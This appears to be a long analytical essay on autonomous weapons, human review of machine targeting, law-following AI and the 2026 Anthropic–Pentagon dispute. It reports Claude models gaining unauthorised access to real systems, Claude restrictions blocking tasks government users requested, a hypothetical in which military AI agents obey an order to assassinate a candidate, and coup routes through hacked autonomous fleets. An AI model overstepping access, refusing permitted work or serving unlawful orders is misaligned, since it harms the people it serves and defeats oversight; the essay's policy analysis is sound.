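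Hawley traces the mismatch to the origins of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a friendly aircraft was unlikely to be in the way. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded skies. Tests before the war had shown that it sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it.

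The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, along with the new software, displays and training this would need. Hawley agrees about the training but is less hopeful about the operators, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over when it fails. The general who asked him to investigate described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says the military's requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

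After the second accident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched no more missiles, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. It is therefore unknown whether permission would have arrived in time to stop a real missile.

### Lavender

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not attack anything. It is relevant here because, if the reports about it are correct, people approved every strike and the harm was still enormous.

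+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army used a program called Lavender early in the Gaza war to find suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known members and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then approved widespread use of the lists.

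One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. A woman on the list was probably a mistake, since the armed groups had no female members. The check would miss a civilian man whom Lavender had marked because he was using a militant's old phone. B. described having "zero added value as a human" apart from providing a stamp of approval.

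The sources also described rules on how many bystanders an attack could kill. The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Because people were easiest to find at home, the army often attacked them there, where their families were likely to be. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on the junior militants Lavender had marked.

The IDF, the Israeli military, denies most of this. It told the Guardian newspaper that it has no artificial intelligence that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. By this account, analysts must independently verify each target, and commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

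Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with this denial. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The officer also stressed that people made the final decisions. But the lecture does not show how long anyone spent on each target in Gaza, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. It attributes how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

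The evidence for the permissive limits is stronger. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*.

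A hypothetical example suggests that the limit on bystander deaths mattered far more than how well officers checked each target's identity. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes on men whom Lavender has marked, 10 of whom are not militants, and the limit is 15 bystander deaths per strike. The rules would then allow up to 1,500 bystander deaths. A perfect reviewer would reject the 10 wrong names, saving those men and up to 150 bystanders, but the other 90 strikes could still kill 1,350 bystanders. Lowering the limit to 5, as B. said the army did for a time, would allow at most 500 bystander deaths even if nobody checked the names. These figures are the most deaths the rules would permit, not estimates of how many people died.

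In the earlier proportionality formula, the limit corresponds to k, the number of civilian deaths that a given military gain can justify. Commanders set the limit and the officers at the screens applied it. Commanders also influenced who became a target. B. said that when the army ran short of targets, superiors shouted for more and officers attacked people with lower ratings. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". The limit, the use of lower ratings and the selection of training data are all choices about the objective.

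Critics of autonomy can answer that without the software, the permissive rules would have applied to far fewer people. In earlier wars, according to the sources, the army attacked only a few dozen senior militants in their homes, and checked each case at length. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. At an hour per name, it would take nearly 18 years of 40-hour weeks. The permissive rules set the harm allowed per strike, but automation, together with the decision to skip careful checks, made far more strikes possible.

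The testimony also complicates Arkin's hope that machines will be free of soldiers' anger. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, B. had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend". But B. added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." A program that feels no anger may still make it easier for angry people to take revenge. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model's mistakes while the army was using it.

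### Experiments on automation bias

An operator with automation bias relies on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and so approves bad strikes. An operator with the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, rejects the machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement, and so may dismiss good identifications.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each.

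In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, more often when the task was harder and slightly more often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know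 a little about a subject are overconfident. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make operators more credulous than no training would.

Changing one's answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, however. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to accept advice, especially from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment also had no real stakes, and participants' backgrounds explained only a little of the difference between their choices.

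Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Civilians (2022) | Cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Response to the adviser's testing | Almost none | Changed answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser |

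Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this. The cadets responded more sensibly to what they learned about the adviser, but they were also much better at the task, so they had more reason to trust their own first answer. The comparison can't separate the effect of training in AI from the effect of being better at telling the aircraft apart. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people started using AI in that time. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director contacted completed the survey.

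Cadets are also not experienced operators. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, whereas a Patriot crew may go weeks without a false alarm. That difference may matter a great deal, because reliable machines seem to make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

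In the example above, about one nomination in three is wrong, so the reviewer is often reminded to be suspicious. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, only about one nomination in 200 would be wrong. There would be far fewer wrong strikes with or without a reviewer, but the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Cases in which people refused, or should have

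The most famous case of a person overruling a machine in a military emergency is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that America would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He did not control the Soviet missiles, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

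Other refusals have involved ordinary attacks. In the 2006 case behind one of Arkin's demonstrations, American commanders found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and declined to bomb them. Finding the fighters would have counted as a success for a target-recognition program.

People have also made terrible decisions that no machine caused. Three weeks before Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. In the Vincennes case that Arkin cites, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the same accident and the Patriot ones as evidence that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Both explanations may be partly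 right, since a system can have the correct information and still present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

Such cases can't show how often human review helps, because a wrongly destroyed airliner leads to an inquiry, while an operator who rejects a bad target may leave no public record. Armies could measure c by slipping known false targets into training exercises and counting how many each reviewer catches.

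### Conditions for effective review

The cases differ less in whether a person was present than in what that person was able to do.

| | Time | Independent information | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado** | About a minute | Little, because of missing codes and poor communications | Yes, but the Army had taught the crew to trust the system |
| **Lavender, as its users described it** | About 20 seconds | None required beyond checking that the target was male | Little, since officers were to treat its selections much like orders |
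| **Soviet false alarm** | Several minutes | Ground radar and knowledge of how a real attack would look | Yes |

Time is the easiest condition to measure. If a careful check takes 10 minutes, one reviewer needs almost five hours for the 29 nominations in the earlier example. If a loitering munition can stay in the air for only two hours, the army would have to add reviewers, accept fewer strikes or shorten the checks. Kahn and colleagues report that a unit of 20 people using Maven, an American targeting system, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to get. The time saved could allow more careful review, unless commanders use all of it to attack more targets.

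Extra time helps little when the reviewer has only the evidence that misled the software. Suppose that 70 per cent of the wrongly flagged vehicles look exactly like guns in the munition's camera image. A reviewer who sees only that image cannot catch more than 30 per cent of the errors without also rejecting real guns. A second drone at a different angle, a radio report from scouts or a map of farms might raise that share a lot. Kahn and colleagues report that, in research on automation bias, the best designs encourage people to check a machine's answer independently. Explanations from the machine can make matters worse if too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI.

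Reviewers must also be able to say no without first proving the machine wrong. If officers can approve a strike in 20 seconds but must write a report to reject one, most will probably approve doubtful cases when they are busy. A quota has a similar effect. Reviewers can also reject too much, as in the last row of the first table, where a cautious reviewer leaves two real targets standing. If those targets are guns shelling a town, people there may die, so the army should measure both kinds of mistake.

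Hawley adds expertise to these conditions. Crews need to accept that the machine can be wrong and to practise on difficult cases until they know when to doubt it. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot trainees how to question the system's classifications and added situations like the two accidents to their exercises. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, that crews still moved on before becoming truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Better training can help, but these results give little reason to think a short course would be enough.

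In some attacks, no amount of training would give people enough time. Hawley accepts highly automated operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each interception. People can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode, where friendly aircraft may fly, and what the computer should count as a missile. In Kuwait, officers could have protected the Tornado before it took off by loading the missing codes and limiting the criteria to the kinds of missile Iraq was known to have.

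## Who sets the objective, and whether a weapon should be able to refuse

The officers in Kuwait could have saved the Tornado because nobody on their side wanted to shoot it down. Better codes and narrower criteria do not help when the person giving the order wants an unlawful result, because a munition that does exactly what its commander intends will produce that result.

Armies have relied partly on soldiers as a check on bad commanders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and some do refuse them. An autonomous weapon needs fewer soldiers, so fewer people are in a position to refuse. This check disappears unless someone builds a substitute into the weapon's objective.

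### Refusal as a check on power

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2032. An American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents obey. They hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. The order is illegal even if the president is immune from prosecution, and a soldier who received it would have a duty to disobey.

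Officials also have selfish reasons to obey the law, since they may go to prison or be sued, but software doesn't fear either. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and treats the law only as a possible source of trouble for that user. It will avoid crimes that investigators would probably trace, but commit others if they are useful.

People's ability to refuse orders matters most as a check when a leader tries to seize power. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny.

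Soldiers' refusal is not a very reliable safeguard. Nearly half the soldiers in the 2006 Iraq survey would not commit even to reporting a comrade who had harmed a civilian. A few refusals may also make no difference. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, observes that coups have succeeded with very few military resources when the timing was excellent and other forces did not block them.

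Still, people are hard to control all at once. Suppose an unlawful order requires 200 soldiers, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing. On average, 10 refuse and 190 carry it out. But if the soldiers decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is only about 1 in 28,000, so the plotters have to expect witnesses who want to stop them. In practice, soldiers copy one another, which makes complete obedience more likely. But 200 munitions running the same software and given the same order would probably either all refuse or all obey.

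### Keeping people who can say no

One argument for keeping people in the chain of command is that they can refuse. It holds even if the munition recognises its targets perfectly, because an operator who must approve each strike can still decline to take part in a massacre.

But that operator may not know enough to object. A camera image of a car does not show whether the passenger is an enemy general or an opposition politician. Someone who sees the mission order and knows the political situation is better placed to refuse than someone who sees only the target. To prevent a coup, an army therefore needs many people whose cooperation the plotters cannot do without, though not necessarily one for each strike.

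Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this idea to military AI in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They recommend that governments buy military AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of them to stage a coup. They also want developers to establish rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and not to help with coups.

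Dividing control of the fleet could make it harder for plotters to seize. If one commander directs the whole fleet and has a 20 per cent chance of joining a plot, the plotters have the same chance of getting the fleet. If ten commanders each direct a tenth of it, and the plot needs at least six of them, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, assuming each has a 20 per cent chance of joining and decides independently. A leader who can replace the commanders with loyalists could undo most of the benefit, so the rule also has to cover who appoints them.

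Keeping people in the chain slows the weapons down, and an enemy can cut the link between the munition and its operator. Dividing control between commanders has smaller drawbacks, because it takes effect before launch and needs no link afterwards. But each commander could still use a tenth of the fleet unlawfully, which may be more than enough to kill civilians.

### Law-following AI

The other answer is to make the machine refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-risk roles, especially in government, should serve their users only within the law. They expect agents to read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, work out what the law requires, and ask human lawyers about hard cases. Arkin's ethical governor instead uses a short list of coded prohibitions.

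They want the law to impose duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. Before a government agency could use an agent in a sensitive role, someone would have to show that it reliably follows the law. They compare this to the rules that keep people with certain criminal convictions out of the armed forces and the FBI. They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and don't insist on obedience to every law.

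A good user doesn't guarantee a law-following agent. Software can fail to learn what its designers intended, as with the munition trained to look for long tubes. Software that does learn it may still help a criminal, because its only objective is then to do what its user wants. The proposal adds a limit for the second case, but developers would have to instil it with the same imperfect training methods. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines these technical constraints. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, a model trained on principles lost most of its restraint when later training rewarded breaking them.

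O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the limit because people can at least change the law through elections. When a company sets a model's moral limits, the model may refuse lawful requests for reasons that many citizens reject. They cite the early 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943.

They also considered keeping AI agents out of government altogether. They take no firm position but doubt that this would be wise, because citizens would lose useful services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI, and rival countries might use AI agents anyway. Their article is mainly about software that works through a computer, so applying it to a loitering munition extends their argument. The munition has too little information to judge most orders. It would make more sense to build the refusal into the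 planning software that turns a mission order into a target profile and a search area, where an order to strike "any heavy vehicle" is plainly visible.

### Who decides what is lawful

A soldier who refuses an order may have to defend that decision in court later, but software has to determine whether to refuse before it acts. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways it might do this.

A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders could interpret the law for itself, but it may reach a conclusion that almost no lawyer accepts, and thousands of copies might then act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide. This would tie its decisions to a recognised authority, provided that it ignores improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. However, many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court. This is probably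 a serious gap in war, where a judge rarely reviews a strike beforehand.

In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the software must accept them, a president who wants an unlawful strike can supply a legal opinion along with the order. Letting the software reject them would allow it to overrule an elected commander-in-chief on what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require this without intruding on the president's authority.

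Courts could also gain too much power. If one judge's ruling changed how every law-following system behaved, that judge could ground an air force. One proposal is to send such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. The panel could settle general rules in advance, but it could not meet during the munition's two-hour flight.

Designers could make the planning software refuse any search area inside the country's own borders unless several separate authorities had approved it. This narrow rule would help prevent uses that hardly anyone would defend, such as assassinating a political candidate. It would also avoid much of the difficulty of judging whether, for example, a strike on a bridge is proportionate, a question on which good lawyers disagree. The software would need only a map and a way to verify the approvals. The rule would not protect foreign civilians,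 who would still depend on the harder rules about distinction and proportionality.

### Whether refusal makes a weapon harder to control

A weapon that can refuse orders is less obedient to its commander by design. Whether it is also less safe depends on what its software may do after refusing. A munition is still under control if it declines to attack and lands in an empty field, but not if it ignores a recall order because it judges the order unlawful, or attacks its commander to prevent a crime. A weapon should therefore be able to refuse only orders to use force, and should never resist people who want to stop it.

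If the software wrongly refuses to fire at the guns shelling the town, people in the town may die. When unlawful orders are rare, most refusals may be wrong. Suppose that 1 order in 10,000 is clearly unlawful, and that the software refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders it will make about 100 wrong refusals and one right one. Commanders would soon treat every refusal as a fault and demand an override, and whoever held the override could again order anything. If a narrower rule refused only 1 lawful order in 10,000 and still caught as many unlawful ones, about half of all refusals would be right, and commanders would have good reason to take each one seriously.

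The WARBENCH results suggest that current general-purpose models' refusals depend more on political sensitivity than on legality. Neither commanders nor the public could rely on such a model, because it might refuse lawful orders or carry out unlawful ones.

A commander can also reword an unlawful order and try again after the software refuses it. If the software refuses 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, then 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A soldier asked to murder someone would remember the request and might warn others, but a fresh copy of a model has no record of earlier attempts. A log of refusals that the commander cannot erase may therefore matter as much as the refusal rate. Arkin's design would send reports of overrides to military lawyers and international authorities, and reports of refusals could go to them too.

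### What an adversary could do with it

An enemy who knows when a weapon will refuse can try to create those conditions. A crude way is to place guns beside farmhouses. If the software also considers legal information, the enemy could forge a ceasefire announcement, a court order or a message that the commander has joined a coup. People fall for forgeries too, but a forgery that fools a single copy of the software will probably fool the whole fleet. Designers can make this harder by accepting legal information only through signed, authenticated channels, but the weapon then could not act on true information that arrived another way.

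Plotters inside the country could exploit refusals in the same way, because they don't need every weapon to obey them if they can keep the rest out of action. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's researchers worry that once armies widely use fully autonomous systems, a skilled hacker could disable some and seize others at the same time, which would be enough to turn a constitutional crisis into the end of democratic government. The post argues that this route is relevant now because of Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

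Training a weapon to refuse does not protect it from someone who can replace its software. Weapons that never refuse have the same weakness, and they also obey anyone who has stolen the commander's credentials. Of the proposals above, buying from several suppliers helps most, because an attacker would need to find flaws in several different systems. This works only if the suppliers do not all build on the same underlying model.

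### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a practical dispute over these questions in early 2026. The department already used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

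In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

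Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave two objections to fully autonomous weapons. The first is that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. The second is that, without oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops exercise every day, and the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

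Neither objection rules out ever letting machines decide to kill. The statement allows that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and says Anthropic offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. Amodei's position is therefore closer to Simpson and Müller's demand for a proven error rate than to the dignity argument.

Better models and tests could resolve the objection about reliability, but resolving the one about oversight also requires institutions, such as rules on who may launch the weapons and who can stop them. Even a model that never misidentified a gun would not resolve the objection about oversight. The statement gives no error rate that would be good enough and does not describe the guardrails.

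Anthropic has released stronger models since February, including Claude Fable 5, but press accounts suggest that its position has not changed. In late August, TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the company still considered today's models too unreliable for autonomous lethal decisions. A month later, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported much the same. Neither article includes new test results or mentions the separate point about oversight of weapons.

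More recently, on 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An autonomous weapon would have to stay within set limits, among other things, so this evidence about reliability in a broad sense supports continued caution. The incidents do not measure how well a model would recognise a self-propelled gun, and a munition's recognition software may not be a language model.

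### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make military decisions. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" for its operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). This is a strong argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public has no comparable way to hold Amodei accountable. If several companies each supplied an essential system with their own list of forbidden missions, together they would have considerable unelected power over how the country fights.

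The department also feared, with some basis, that a model might stop working in the middle of an operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once prevented Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Law-following AI would raise the same concern, because a commander would lose the use of the software whether a contract or a statute made it stop.

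Amodei called it contradictory to label the company a security risk while threatening to compel its cooperation as essential to national security. But both can be true, because a supplier that might withhold its product is a bigger risk when that product is essential.

The department's assurances were less convincing. Parnell said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" or for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. If so, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have restricted the department little at the time. The department may have wanted to keep those uses available for later or avoid a precedent. Limiting AI to "lawful" uses may also protect people less than Parnell implied. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble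 them into a profile of almost anyone.

An "any lawful use" clause also depends on who interprets the law. Toropin and O'Brien recall that in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, and said he wanted lawyers who did not "attempt to be roadblocks to anything". This weakens the assurance that somebody inside the department would object to an unlawful order, though it doesn't show that anyone gave one.

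The table compares the kinds of limit in dispute, using two invented orders.

| Limit | Who applies it | A lawful autonomous strike on enemy guns | An autonomous strike on a political opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for "any lawful use" | The department and its lawyers | Allowed | Forbidden, but the contract does not make the software refuse |
| Anthropic's contract | The company | Forbidden | Forbidden |
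| Law-following software | The software, using an agreed interpretation of the law | Allowed | Refused |

Anthropic's ban therefore differed from a soldier's refusal of an unlawful order, because the company objected in advance to a whole category of use, most of which might be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal could in principle give the department the lawful strikes it wants while keeping a check on unlawful ones. But it would not resolve Amodei's objection about reliability, since a model designed to follow the law can still misidentify a harvester as a gun.

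### What other companies accepted

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts. According to Toropin and O'Brien, Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying its technology to a new internal military network when the dispute became public. Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use". If the department held the other three to that condition, they gave up any right to forbid lawful military uses of their technology, including its use in lawful autonomous weapons.

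A company that accepts that clause could still keep some influence by training its models to refuse clearly illegal requests, running them on its own servers, or having its engineers watch for misuse. But a promise that the department will follow existing law and its own directives adds little protection, because the department can rewrite its directives. If rivals will supply a similar model, one company's refusal may delay an autonomous weapon or make it slightly worse, but will probably not prevent it. A soldier's refusal has the same weakness when the commander can easily find another soldier.

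### Two courts and a pending petition

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company brought two cases. They ended in opposite results within about a month.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| **Main finding** | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety | The department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national security risk |
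| **Result** | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban on Anthropic, and an order barring military contractors from any business with it | Upheld the other designation, which keeps Claude out of the department's systems |

Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. According to TechRadar, the court also found that the government kept working closely with Anthropic after publicly portraying it as a threat. That weakens the claim that the company was dangerous, though a department may need months to replace software it relies on.

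The appeals court held instead that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, rather than because the company favoured more regulation of AI. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. He concluded that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

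These rulings concern procurement, retaliation and fair procedure. They do not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, or whether a weapon should be able to refuse an order. But the September ruling affects suppliers' incentives. If the government may exclude a company for keeping a restriction, suppliers have a strong commercial reason to remove restrictions, possibly including a model's ability to refuse unlawful orders. A statute requiring military systems to follow the law would change this, because the company would then be complying with the law instead of imposing its own terms.

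On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, although the panel had found the procedure fair. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

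## Whether laws and treaties regulate autonomy or the objective

The courts in the Anthropic cases ruled on who may supply the Pentagon's software. Rules on what an army may build and use come mainly from military directives and the law of war. Governments are now arguing over a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A rule for the loitering munition might limit its autonomy, for instance by requiring an operator to approve each strike. It might instead limit the objective, by allowing the munition to attack only guns, search only a small area or fly for only ten minutes. Or it might leave both to the army but require evidence before launch, such as results from a trial with 3,000 civilian vehicles. Most rules on autonomous weapons in force or under discussion limit the objective or require evidence, though people often describe all such rules as limits on autonomy.

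### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" makes this a loose limit on autonomy. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The directive does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. People must decide how, when, where and why to use it, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. An officer who chose the guns, the box and the two-hour clock could meet this standard without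 seeing the target.

The directive sets stricter requirements for evidence. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input. This restricts the objective, but the commander chooses the time and area, and the directive sets no maximum for either. If the weapon's software changes, for instance through machine learning, the department must test the weapon again.

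Senior officials must approve the weapons the directive covers, in addition to the normal weapons review. Three of them, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The department must tell Congress about any waiver, and until the end of 2029 it must report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

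None of these steps bans a category of weapon. A munition that hunted people without supervision could enter service if it passed the tests and legal review and officials approved it. This fits the view that people should judge each weapon by what it will do. But the department writes the standard, applies it and grants the waivers, so how well the directive protects civilians depends on the department's own officials.

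How a weapon is regulated also depends on definitions. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. To avoid the stricter category, an office might call "all self-propelled guns in the box" a group. The Geneva chair's reading of the expert group's definition rules this out.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warned in July that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into its weapons. Tan favoured updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The January 2023 version was still in force in late March, when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer, and Tan's article suggests that the Pentagon had not settled the matter by July.

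Pressure on the review process will probably grow. The Pentagon aims for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says the command's mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A review that requires two rounds of senior signatures suits a few expensive weapons better than many cheap ones with frequent software updates. The department could respond by hiring more testers or granting more waivers.

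### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. To do this, lawyers mainly need evidence, such as whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target.

The article does not create an international reviewer or require states to publish their conclusions, and it binds only parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Turkey is not a party either. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the Geneva meeting in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

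Reviewing an artillery shell is fairly simple because the shell that lawyers examine behaves like the ones gunners fire years later. The autonomous munition's behaviour, however, depends on its software and on the box the officer draws. Lawyers cannot examine every possible box, but they can set part of the objective by attaching conditions to their approval, such as a ban on launching the munition where there are more than five civilian vehicles.

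A weapon that keeps learning is harder to review. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's recognition software every week on new footage. The munition keeps the same name, warhead and list of targets, but its software may now classify different things as guns than the version the lawyers approved. Repeating the trial with 3,000 civilian vehicles for each update would take 156,000 vehicles a year. If the army skipped the trials, and each update had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody corrected, the chance of at least one such fault would pass 50 per cent after 35 updates.

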